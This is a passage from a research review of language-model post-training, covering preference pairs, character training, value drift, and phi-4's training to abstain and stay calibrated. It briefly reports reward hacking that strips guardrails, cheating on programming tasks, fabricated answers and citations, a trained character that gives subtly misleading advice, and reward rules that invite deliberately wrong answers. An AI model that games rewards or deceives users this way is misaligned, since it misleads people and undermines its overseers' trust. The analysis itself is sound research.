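In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what reasoning models learn from such pairs. They had one model write correct and incorrect solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems, then trained Nemotron-8B on every combination of the two. Its mathematics score rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the combination. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse helped a little. In a separate experiment, choosing pairs by how well each step followed from the last most reliably produced a gain from less data. The model seems to learn more about how to write out an argument than about which answers are right.

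The gain from reversed labels is also hard to reconcile with delta learning, under which a contrast in the wrong direction should do harm. In one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, training a model to prefer a weaker model's answers did lower the average by 0.7 points. Lee and colleagues' gains are small enough that some of them may come from the extra training itself.

The older view persists in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, which puts DPO second because "taste and safety are preference-shaped". It warns that reinforcement learning would otherwise remove politeness or a guardrail for a slightly higher completion rate. The guide bases this argument on experience with reward hacking and doesn't provide an ablation.

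The two views are more compatible than they seem. Ettinger and colleagues chose their preference pairs to improve reasoning, and the pairs also improved chat. A large model's responses differ from a tiny model's in accuracy, coherence, length and layout, and DPO trains on all of these differences.

### Habits that give the label away

Mixing style and substance in this way is the basis of the main criticism of delta learning. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that two fixed models always differ in superficial habits, and that a policy can satisfy the DPO loss by learning those habits. Suppose that the large model uses headings in a share p_c of its answers and the small one in a share p_r. Someone who guesses which answer is the chosen one from headings alone will be right with probability

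½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

If the shares are 80% and 30%, that is 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the same two models write them all. With a pool of models and a judge, the model that uses more headings sometimes writes the rejected answer, so headings become a less reliable clue. The proof for the simple classifier allows for errors only if they seldom line up with the student's own, so it doesn't cover a habit that recurs in every pair.

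Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset built from many models and a judge, kept its prompts, and generated new answers with fixed pairs of models. The original data improved all six models they trained first. Answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made three of them worse and did little for the rest. For OLMo 2 1B, the original data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average.

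They also checked how easily surface features distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one. Qwen3 32B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 81% of cases, whereas the chosen answer was longer in 55% of cases in the original data. On grade-school mathematics, a classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another, where 0.5 is chance. During training, the policy learned to rank the fixed pairs much more accurately than the judged ones without doing better on benchmarks.

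These results conflict with Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged data for both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and with the development of Olmo 3 Instruct, where Qwen pairs did as well as judged ones. The models and generators differ between these studies. Curci and colleagues did not manipulate the style features directly, so they have not shown that those features caused the poor scores. As an indirect test, they drew answers from nine models without a judge. This improved on the fixed pairs for three of four trained models, but scores stayed well below those from judged data. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which preferring a 7B search model to its 3B version lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

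Delta learning seems to work for some combinations of models and fail for others, and nobody can yet predict which. Olmo 3 Think is particularly open to the criticism because all its pairs came from the same two models, as there were too few open reasoning models to form a pool. Part of its gain on AlpacaEval may therefore come from adopting Qwen's layout and phrasing. Curci and colleagues treat such features as noise, but they matter to anyone studying how DPO affects style.

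### Longer reinforcement learning

The 7B ablation stopped after 1,000 steps, with the DPO branch still ahead in chat. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32B model for longer. They released it as Olmo 3 Think after 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

| Measure, 32B | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 LC | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
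| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Longer training removed all of DPO's gain in chat, while most other scores rose or held steady. The 9.5-point fall is far larger than the noise in AlpacaEval. The team stopped because it ran out of compute while overall performance was still improving, so a longer run might have lowered the chat score further.

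An equal score doesn't prove that the model went back to writing as it did after SFT, or that DPO made no lasting difference. No 32B run skipped DPO, but if the 7B pattern holds at this size, a model that did would have ended well below 69.1.

The same table counts against part of the warning in *What Broke & Why*. Reinforcement learning did lower the chat score, but the safety score rose by 18 points after DPO, even though the training prompts had no safety category.

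A smaller experiment suggests one cause. The team trained the 7B SFT model with reinforcement learning on precise instructions alone. As its IFEval score rose, its AlpacaEval score fell. A program that checks such instructions gives full reward to any reply that meets them, even if the prose is stilted. When the team trained on the full mix of prompts instead, the model did about as well on IFEval and kept its AlpacaEval score. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this to the judge's reward, which encourages well-formed replies. But the mix also contained mathematics and code, and a smaller share of precise instructions, so the judge may not be the only cause.

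The 32B model trained on the same mix, including the judge, but its chat score still fell. Between steps 750 and 2,300 it gained 20 points on IFBench and lost five on AlpacaEval, much like the model trained on instructions alone. The mix may only have delayed the decline. Chat scores don't always fall during reinforcement learning, since the released 7B Think model gained 1.5 points on AlpacaEval in that stage. But Olmo 3 Instruct, which also trained without a KL penalty, lost chat quality at both sizes.

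### Other tests of the starting point

The closest parallel to the Olmo ablation is *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to follow instructions with many conditions. A preference stage teaches soft conditions, such as an encouraging tone, and RLVR then teaches hard ones, such as valid JSON. In the preference stage, each chosen answer has three rejected ones, written after dropping half the soft conditions, dropping all of them, or reversing their meaning.

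Leaving out the preference stage made the results worse for both models tested. Training from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint gave a strict IFEval score of 90.4 with both stages and 85.1 with RLVR alone. The IFBench scores were 50.3 and 42.2. Programs score both tests, so practice with tone and other soft conditions somehow helped the model meet conditions that a program can check. This fits the capability view better than the idea that preference training only changes style.

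The benefit depends on the preference pairs. When Hong and colleagues used all the conditions in both stages, adding DPO before RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B's strict IFEval score from 81.6 to 84.5 but left IFBench at about 41. All these results come from single runs. The full method also raised the Tülu model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 6.3 to 7.1 out of 10. But Hong and colleagues don't report an MT-Bench score for the version without the preference stage, so *STAIF* does not test the claim about style.

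Other recent work examines the starting point for reinforcement learning without removing DPO. The Thomson models, built for legal, tax and news research, go through two rounds of DPO before reinforcement learning. In some pairs, the chosen answer starts a search, and the rejected one is written from memory with invented citations. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) measured the model's expected best reward over k attempts at tasks held out from DPO. DPO raised this reward for every k they tried, much as it raised pass@K for Olmo.

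A better starting point doesn't guarantee a better final model. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares three ways to begin reinforcement learning. On text tasks, models that started from SFT finished with an average score of 47.5, while those that went straight to reinforcement learning reached 51.9. Models that started with on-policy distillation did best, at 59.2. In that method, the model writes its own answers and learns to match a stronger model's token probabilities on them. The paper did not test DPO. The Olmo result shows that DPO can be better preparation than SFT alone, but not whether another method would work just as well. None of these experiments measures how replacing DPO would affect tone.

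## Tone: character training with preference pairs

Developers can also use DPO for character training, which gives a model a lasting manner such as dry humour or gentleness. Anthropic and OpenAI both do character training but have not published full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They gave eleven characters, from humorous and poetic to deliberately malicious, to three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). When a user asks where to buy steroids, the ordinary Llama model replies that it can't help. The sarcastic version also declines, but first says the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

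All three models had already completed their developers' post-training, so the character training was an extra stage at the end of the pipeline rather than a step between SFT and reinforcement learning. It still shows how DPO affects tone when the preference pairs are about tone.

### From a description to a character

Maiya and colleagues first write a "constitution" for each character, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's list describes it as ready to tease gently and to joke about its own imperfections.

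A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then receives the constitution in its system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and answers a set of prompts in character, which produces the chosen answers. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution, and its replies become the rejected answers. No judge compares the two sets of answers. Some prompts come from an existing SFT dataset, and others are new and meant to bring out each trait.

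The two answers differ in more than character, because GLM 4.5 Air has its own vocabulary and layout. If the same model wrote both answers, once with the constitution and once without, the pairs would isolate the character better.

The DPO step uses β = 0.1 and adds a KL penalty on each token and a likelihood term, with a weight of 0.1, that trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. Without these additions, a preference for sarcasm might grow unchecked, as the preference for section headings did in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

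The last step is SFT on text that the DPO model writes about itself. The model answers each of ten prompts, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times. In one reply, the nonchalant Llama explained its name as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The data also includes 2,000 conversations between two copies of the model. In one, two sarcastic copies discussed watching paint dry in extreme detail. This "introspection" data is meant to teach nuances of the character that the constitution leaves out.

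### Staying in character

A model's description of its own personality is a poor guide to how it behaves. Maiya and colleagues therefore offered each model two traits at a time, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model read the reply and guessed which trait the model had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 such guesses to calculate an Elo rating for each of about 150 traits.

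Training spread the ratings out, meaning the models' preferences became stronger in both directions. Models trained on the loving character, for instance, moved away from arrogance, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. Training on that character also gave three rather different models similar personalities, raising the average rank correlation between their ratings from 0.44 to 0.87.

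GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the chosen answers and served as the judge. Some of the convergence may come from the three students learning their teacher's writing style, which the teacher then recognised. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend checks with human raters and other judges.

They also tested whether the models would stay in character by giving them 500 new prompts, each with an added instruction to drop any role-play and respond naturally. A separate classifier then tried to identify the character from each reply. Models that had only a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state as it writes, preserved the character well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The full method did best on average and beat DPO without the introspection step.

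In another test, the first reply in a conversation was an ordinary one from the original model, and the user then asked the trained model to "tell me more". The first two rows below give the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) on the second reply. The other rows give the share of comparisons in which GLM 4.5 Air rated the full method's answers more coherent than the alternative's.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
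|---|---|---|---|
| In character on second turn, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character on second turn, full method | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

Much of the robustness evidently came from the SFT step, but the examples for that step came from the DPO model, so SFT was reinforcing a character that DPO had already trained in. The comparisons lack the most informative control, SFT directly on GLM's in-character answers.

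Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training has little effect on general ability, except for the malicious character, whose constitution asks for subtly misleading advice. Training on this character cut Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.4 to 53.9. The two benevolent characters, "loving" and "flourishing", lowered it by only two or three points. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, they lowered Qwen's score from 54.7 to about 47.5, a fall several times larger than the standard error. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by more than ten points. General ability seems to have been preserved overall, though some scores changed, and none of the five benchmarks covers programming or long tasks.

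### The case for imitation alone

If SFT can teach tone by itself, preference pairs may be unnecessary. Zhou, Liu and colleagues made the best-known argument for this view in *LIMA* (2023). They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model by SFT alone on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 in a uniform, helpful tone. (The same dataset later supplied prompts for *Open Character Training*.) Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough.

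Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The competitors also started from different base models, and the workers chose the better answer overall instead of rating tone. Testing what preference training adds would require comparing versions of LIMA with and without it. The result still shows that SFT on a small, consistent dataset can turn a base model into a presentable assistant.

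A simple style may need even fewer examples. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B to answer in a conversational tone suited to speech. With 100 examples, most configurations produced conversational answers more than 90% of the time, while a system prompt alone consistently failed. They counted an answer as conversational if it reached 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which depends on the length of words and sentences, so the result is better evidence of simplicity than of warmth.

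*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with and without a preference stage. Seven experts wrote and revised answers that follow Islamic ethical and legal traditions, including their conventions for presenting scholarly disagreement and avoiding polemical language. In blind tests on 150 prompts, experts preferred the SFT model in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. After the team added 5,400 preference pairs, experts preferred the new model in 28.0% of judgments and the SFT model in 20.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of the pairs set an expert answer against a model's unacceptable one. Since SFT had already taught the model to write like the experts, these pairs may have added little.

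In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025), DPO did clearly worse than SFT at making Llama 3.1 8B express emotions such as anger and joy. In representative runs, open-ended answers carried the intended emotion 73.5% of the time after SFT and 57.8% after DPO. Further DPO training had unpredictable effects and consistently harmed the writing. However, the two methods used different data. The SFT examples were everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone. The DPO pairs came from a collection of texts by different people, sorted by emotion, so the two texts in a pair probably differed in much besides emotion.

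Putting examples in the prompt worked better than either, at 87.3%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured this when no user was trying to break the character, so it is consistent with Maiya and colleagues' finding that prompting was weak when a user did try.

DPO may also be more likely than SFT to reduce general ability. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) trained models to score high or low on each of five personality traits. In one set of results, the original model averaged 53.0 on general benchmarks. The ten SFT versions scored between 56.2 and 60.0, but the DPO versions ranged from 35.8 to 58.7, and six scored below the original.

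Other results favour DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared DPO with SFT on the chosen answers in UltraFeedback. For Llama 3 8B, DPO won about 5% of AlpacaEval comparisons and SFT won just under 3%. The gap was much wider for Mistral 7B. The paper points out that UltraFeedback's chosen answers were never meant to be imitated, which is probably why Geng and colleagues also found that SFT on such answers did harm. LIMA's examples, by contrast, were carefully selected.

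After SFT, a model can also describe a style correctly but fail to write in it. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) trains a model to plan a fictional character's style before writing the line. After SFT, the model sometimes planned correctly but wrote a line that didn't follow the plan. The paper adds a DPO stage to correct this, using rejected lines that the SFT model generated without the list of the character's typical words.

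The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided fixed numbers of training examples between SFT and DPO across four tasks, in more than 1,000 training runs. SFT alone was best with fewer than about 1,000 examples. With more, a larger share of preference pairs usually worked better. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, using 5,000 examples, a quarter of them for SFT, worked as well as using 20,000, three-quarters of them for SFT. These tests measured task performance, not tone, but they suggest why LIMA did so well with 1,000 examples and why larger projects still add a preference stage.

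Methods other than DPO can also go further than imitation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of character training, uses synthetic documents, SFT on answers produced with a constitution in the prompt, and reinforcement learning with a judge that rewards following the constitution.

### OpenAI's advice to developers

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for customers who train its models on their own data, recommends SFT for "customizing response structure or tone" but not for tasks where quality is subjective. It recommends DPO for subjective preferences, which also include tone, along with politeness. It suggests running SFT on some of the preferred answers first, then DPO on the preference pairs. This division makes sense if a developer can demonstrate the basic style but finds the finer points easier to recognise than to write down.

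The guide's example goes straight to DPO, so it doesn't test that workflow. For a fictional company with a cheerful brand voice, GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of replies, each with one enthusiastic and one blunt version. After DPO on 400 of the pairs, the model's average friendliness score rose from 2.5 to about 3.0 on a 0-to-4 scale. Emojis and exclamation marks count towards the score, and the guide reports no SFT result for comparison.

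OpenAI's current DPO guide still recommends the method for chat messages with the right tone and style, and still suggests SFT first. Microsoft (2026) also lists style, tone and brand voice among the best uses of DPO on its own platform. However, OpenAI is closing its service. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to start training jobs since May 2026, and the remaining customers will lose that option on 6 January 2027.

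### Where a model's values come from

A model's manner includes both its phrasing and the positions it takes. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked these positions in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout training in *Value Drifts* (2025). They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

SFT had a large effect early in training. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, made it more supportive instead. Both shifts matched the training data, since 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

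Preference training on two common datasets then changed much less. With UltraFeedback, DPO moved stances by at most 13 points on the three topics for which Bhatia and colleagues give figures. They call the effect of preference training in general minimal, which is too strong, because SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points and PPO by 20.

They attribute the small changes to the preference pairs. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar positions and differ in verbosity, tone or writing style. If both answers are neutral on immigration but one is friendlier, DPO teaches the model mainly to be friendlier.

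To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO on pairs that favoured the supportive answers raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 53 points. Reversing the labels moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO barely changed the model's position in either case, probably because of its KL penalty.

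*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) found a similar reliance on style inside the model. Repeating the preference training with the internal features associated with style removed improved TruthfulQA scores at both model sizes. But it also made the smaller model much worse at reasoning, so style and substance are not always separable.

Character training fits this account. Its pairs contrast an answer in character with an ordinary one, so DPO has a character to teach.

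A standard pipeline can also shift a model's values at the DPO stage, as it did with Olmo 3 Instruct. A July 2026 study ranked 265 values at each training stage of the 7B model, based on its answers to 43,960 questions that each posed an implicit choice between two of the values. The rankings changed most during SFT and DPO and very little during reinforcement learning. Many of the values moved together with the model's willingness to refuse requests, so the shifts may reflect one broad change more than hundreds of separate ones.

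The study suggests that reinforcement learning had little effect because it used only verifiable rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, since a judge model also scored general chat at that stage.

At Google, SFT seems to account for more. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The two versions behaved similarly in tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team did not expect this and warns against assuming it holds for other model families. The tests concern safety, so the later training stages may still have changed Gemini's tone.

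Even when SFT sets a model's values, those values may come from another developer's preference training. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote answers in the dataset and tends to give neutral, refusal-like replies. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback.

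## Admitting ignorance: phi-4 and training on uncertainty

Preference pairs can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know something, but only if the labels depend on what that model knows. InstructGPT's labellers favoured hedging in general, so the model hedged even about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. Microsoft took a more selective approach with phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), phi-4 would almost never admit ignorance without special training. If asked to name the 297th-highest-ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible answer.

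### Pairs built from the model's own record

The team took trivia questions from collections such as TriviaQA and had phi-4 attempt each one several times to estimate its chance of answering correctly. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each question and an abstention, a reply that declines to answer for lack of knowledge. It also turned each question into a bogus one that sounds real but is impossible to answer. For instance, it might replace Amelia Earhart with an unknown Edgar Greenwood in a question about crossing the Atlantic.

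SFT and DPO used this material under different rules:

| Phi-4's attempts at the question | SFT example | DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Correct answer | Correct answer over abstention |
| Usually right, sometimes wrong | Correct answer | Correct answer over abstention, and abstention over wrong answer |
| Usually wrong, sometimes right | Abstention | Correct answer over abstention, and abstention over wrong answer |
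| Always wrong | Abstention | Abstention over wrong answer |
| Bogus question | Abstention | – |

The pairs rank a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, which a single SFT example can't do.

The DPO rules depend on whether phi-4 ever succeeds or fails, not how often. If each rule adds one pair, a question that phi-4 gets right once in ten attempts produces one pair favouring answering and one favouring abstaining. An even split leaves the odds of answering roughly where the SFT model put them, as in the earlier example of short and long answers. SFT's majority rule would then largely determine whether phi-4 answers such questions, and DPO would clearly shift the odds only when phi-4 was always right or always wrong.

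Each reply in a DPO pair consisted of only its first five tokens, which are usually enough to determine whether the model answers or abstains. The cut also prevents length bias. However, an answer that begins by restating the question may not reach the disputed fact in five tokens. A correct and a wrong answer could then look identical, and their two pairs would train the model in opposite directions.

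### Phi-4's two rounds of DPO

Phi-4 went through SFT and two rounds of DPO, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The abstention pairs were a small part of its preference training. Data on unknown facts and safety made up 3,000 of about 250,000 pairs in the first round and 44,000 of about 840,000 in the second.

Most of the first round used pivotal token search, a new method for finding single tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct final answer. The search takes an answer that a program can check, samples many continuations from different points in it, and measures the share that are correct. It keeps dividing the answer until it isolates a token at which that share changes sharply. The text before the token becomes the prompt, and two possible next tokens become the chosen and rejected replies. Ordinary DPO on whole answers would also reinforce any risky step in a solution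 that happened to end well.

The second round used whole answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4. GPT-4o rated them for accuracy, style and detail. About two-thirds of the general pairs were labelled by accuracy alone, and the rest by the average of the three ratings.

| Measure | SFT | First round only | Second round only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
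| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| SimpleQA | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The first round raised the Arena-Hard chat score by almost ten points, although its data were mainly multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. The benchmark's judge presumably rewards correct answers, among other things, which fits Ettinger and colleagues' view of preference training as a way to improve capability.

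### How the SimpleQA score hides the gain

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, most of them obscure. A model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains. Abdin and colleagues found that phi-4 attempted fewer and fewer questions over the course of post-training. OSS Report's *phi 4*, an unofficial summary, gives the shares of wrong and unattempted questions at the start and end, and the correct shares follow by subtraction:

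| Share of SimpleQA questions | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Wrong | 90.0% | 15.8% |
| Not attempted | 3.2% | 81.1% |

Phi-4's share of correct answers fell by 3.7 percentage points, while its share of wrong answers fell by 74 points. Users are better off with the final model if a wrong answer does more than a twentieth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

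The usual score, F1, hides this improvement. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If c is the share correct and a the share attempted, it simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

Abdin and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses on every question, gets 6% right, and scores 6%. After training, it might get 3% right, get 3% wrong, and abstain on the rest. Its score would fall slightly, to 5.7%, even though it had eliminated nearly all its errors.

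This formula gives phi-4 a score of 5.2 from the shares above, but the report lists 3.0, which is much closer to the plain share of correct answers. With either calculation, the share correct cannot exceed the score, so the SFT checkpoint answered at most 3.7% correctly. Most of the loss in correct answers therefore came before DPO. SFT probably taught much of the abstention too, so the final result doesn't show the effect of the preference pairs alone.

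SimpleQA is also too hard to show whether phi-4 abstains at the right times. When the final model attempted a question, it was wrong five times out of six. If a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good, a model that always abstained would do better than phi-4.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave a range of open models 500 easier questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, another trivia collection. With no instructions about abstaining, phi-4 abstained on only 6%, so it had not learned to abstain indiscriminately. It probably still guessed too often, since it is unlikely to have known 94% of the answers. Twelve checkpoints of smaller models were right only 35% to 61% of the time when forced to answer questions from the same collections. Abdin and colleagues also acknowledge that phi-4 sometimes invents a biography for a plausible name.

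### Are pairs better than imitation or a reward for correctness?

Rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to guess when it doesn't know. If its best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns an average reward of p and abstaining earns nothing, so even a 1% chance makes guessing worthwhile. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this incentive as a key limitation of RLVR.

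Giving partial credit for abstention reduces the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention, so the model should answer only when p, its probability of being correct, exceeds t. However, Moon notes, citing Che and colleagues, that reinforcement learning with an option to abstain can also make a model abstain on everything.

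The case against SFT on "I don't know" replies is weaker. Suppose the model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and abstention is the target for 30% of them. The best an SFT model can do is abstain on each question with 30% probability. DPO with a small β would make the model answer nearly all of them. That is better if the majority label is right for the whole group, but if abstention were the target for 70%, DPO would make the model abstain on nearly every question and lose nearly all the correct answers.

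Abdin and colleagues used abstentions in both SFT and DPO when training phi-4 and did not test them separately, so their results don't show the effect of each stage alone. Moon tested a form of imitation on the 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct. The prompt stated a threshold of 50% or 90%, and the training target was an answer only if the model's estimated chance of being right exceeded it. Moon estimated this chance by asking the model whether its own answer was correct and adjusting its response with labelled data.

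The trained model was far too cautious at a threshold of 75%, which it had not seen in training. It abstained on about 94% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with an estimate above 75%. However, when Moon added an instruction to keep the reply to a few words, the share of questions it answered rose from 1% to more than 93%. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same instruction still made it answer almost all of them.

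The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at the unseen threshold than it would have by always abstaining. SFT therefore sometimes, but not always, produces a poor balance between answering and abstaining. Moon did not train on preference pairs for comparison, so the claim that they do better is plausible but unproven.

### Overconfidence after preference training

Preference training can also worsen a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers in which it has 80% confidence are right. Training can change either of two kinds of confidence without changing the other: the probability the model assigns to a token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and the confidence it expresses in words, such as "I'm 80% sure".

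Moon measured token probabilities at successive stages of four open training recipes: Olmo 3 Instruct, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. On 500 multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the chosen option minus the model's accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points between SFT and the end of preference training. It rose in all four recipes, while accuracy hardly changed.

Most of this increase is easy to reverse. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant T before converting them into probabilities:

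P(option i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. If training multiplies all its scores by 1.5, that probability rises to 78%, but the model still picks the same option and is right just as often. Dividing the scores by a temperature T of 1.5 restores the original 70%. Preference training had exaggerated the confidence of the models Moon tested, but once Moon fitted a temperature to each checkpoint, the calibration error after preference training was within about 1.5 points of the error after SFT. Preference training also barely changed the models' ability to give higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

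*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes poor calibration in aligned models to "preference collapse" that carries over from preference training to other questions. DPO with a small β amplifies a majority preference in a similar way. The proposed remedy is further fine-tuning on domain-specific knowledge instead of new preference pairs. The paper argues that models can be calibrated without losing performance only up to a point. Beyond that point, it adds a penalty for calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

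Temperature scaling doesn't change a number that the model has already written. When Moon asked the models how likely their answers were to be right, most of the probabilities they gave were close to the maximum. These probabilities barely matched the models' decisions about whether to answer. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, the models answered only about six percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

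Their decisions depended much more on wording. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than a percentage point. Phi-4 behaved similarly, with its abstention rate rising only from 38% to 41%. When a separate test stated the probability that an answer was right, phi-4 did respond to the threshold, but it evidently did not apply the same reasoning to its own uncertainty.

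In these tests, results under the stated scoring rule improved between SFT and the end of preference training in all four recipes, even as the option probabilities became more overconfident. A model's multiple-choice calibration is therefore a poor guide to how well it decides when to abstain.

### Pairs that reward an honest tone

Preference pairs can also target how a model conveys confidence. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) creates such pairs with a game between two models, in which a speaker answers a question and a simulated listener decides whether to accept the answer. The preference depends on both whether the answer is right and whether the listener accepts it. A confident tone therefore helps when the answer is right, but counts against the speaker if it persuades the listener to accept a wrong one.

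Phi-4's pairs contrast answering with abstaining, whereas LACIE can also teach a model to sound less certain while still answering. LACIE addresses both explicit statements of confidence and implicit signals of it.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and 70B on TriviaQA. The models became better calibrated, meaning the simulated listener's acceptance of their answers matched the answers' correctness more closely. They also became much more truthful on TruthfulQA, which was not part of the training, and abstained more often. The calibration gain would be smaller for people who respond to the same wording differently than the simulated listener does.

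### Rewarding confidence directly

Reinforcement learning can teach stated confidence without pairs. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

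p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p, so the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so finding better answers also raises the reward. For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.04 if the stated confidence is 20% and −0.45 if it is 90%. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.2 in both cases.

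*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, could encourage deliberately wrong answers. If this loss replaced the Brier score, an honest 50% guess would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that the model knows to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, would earn 0.

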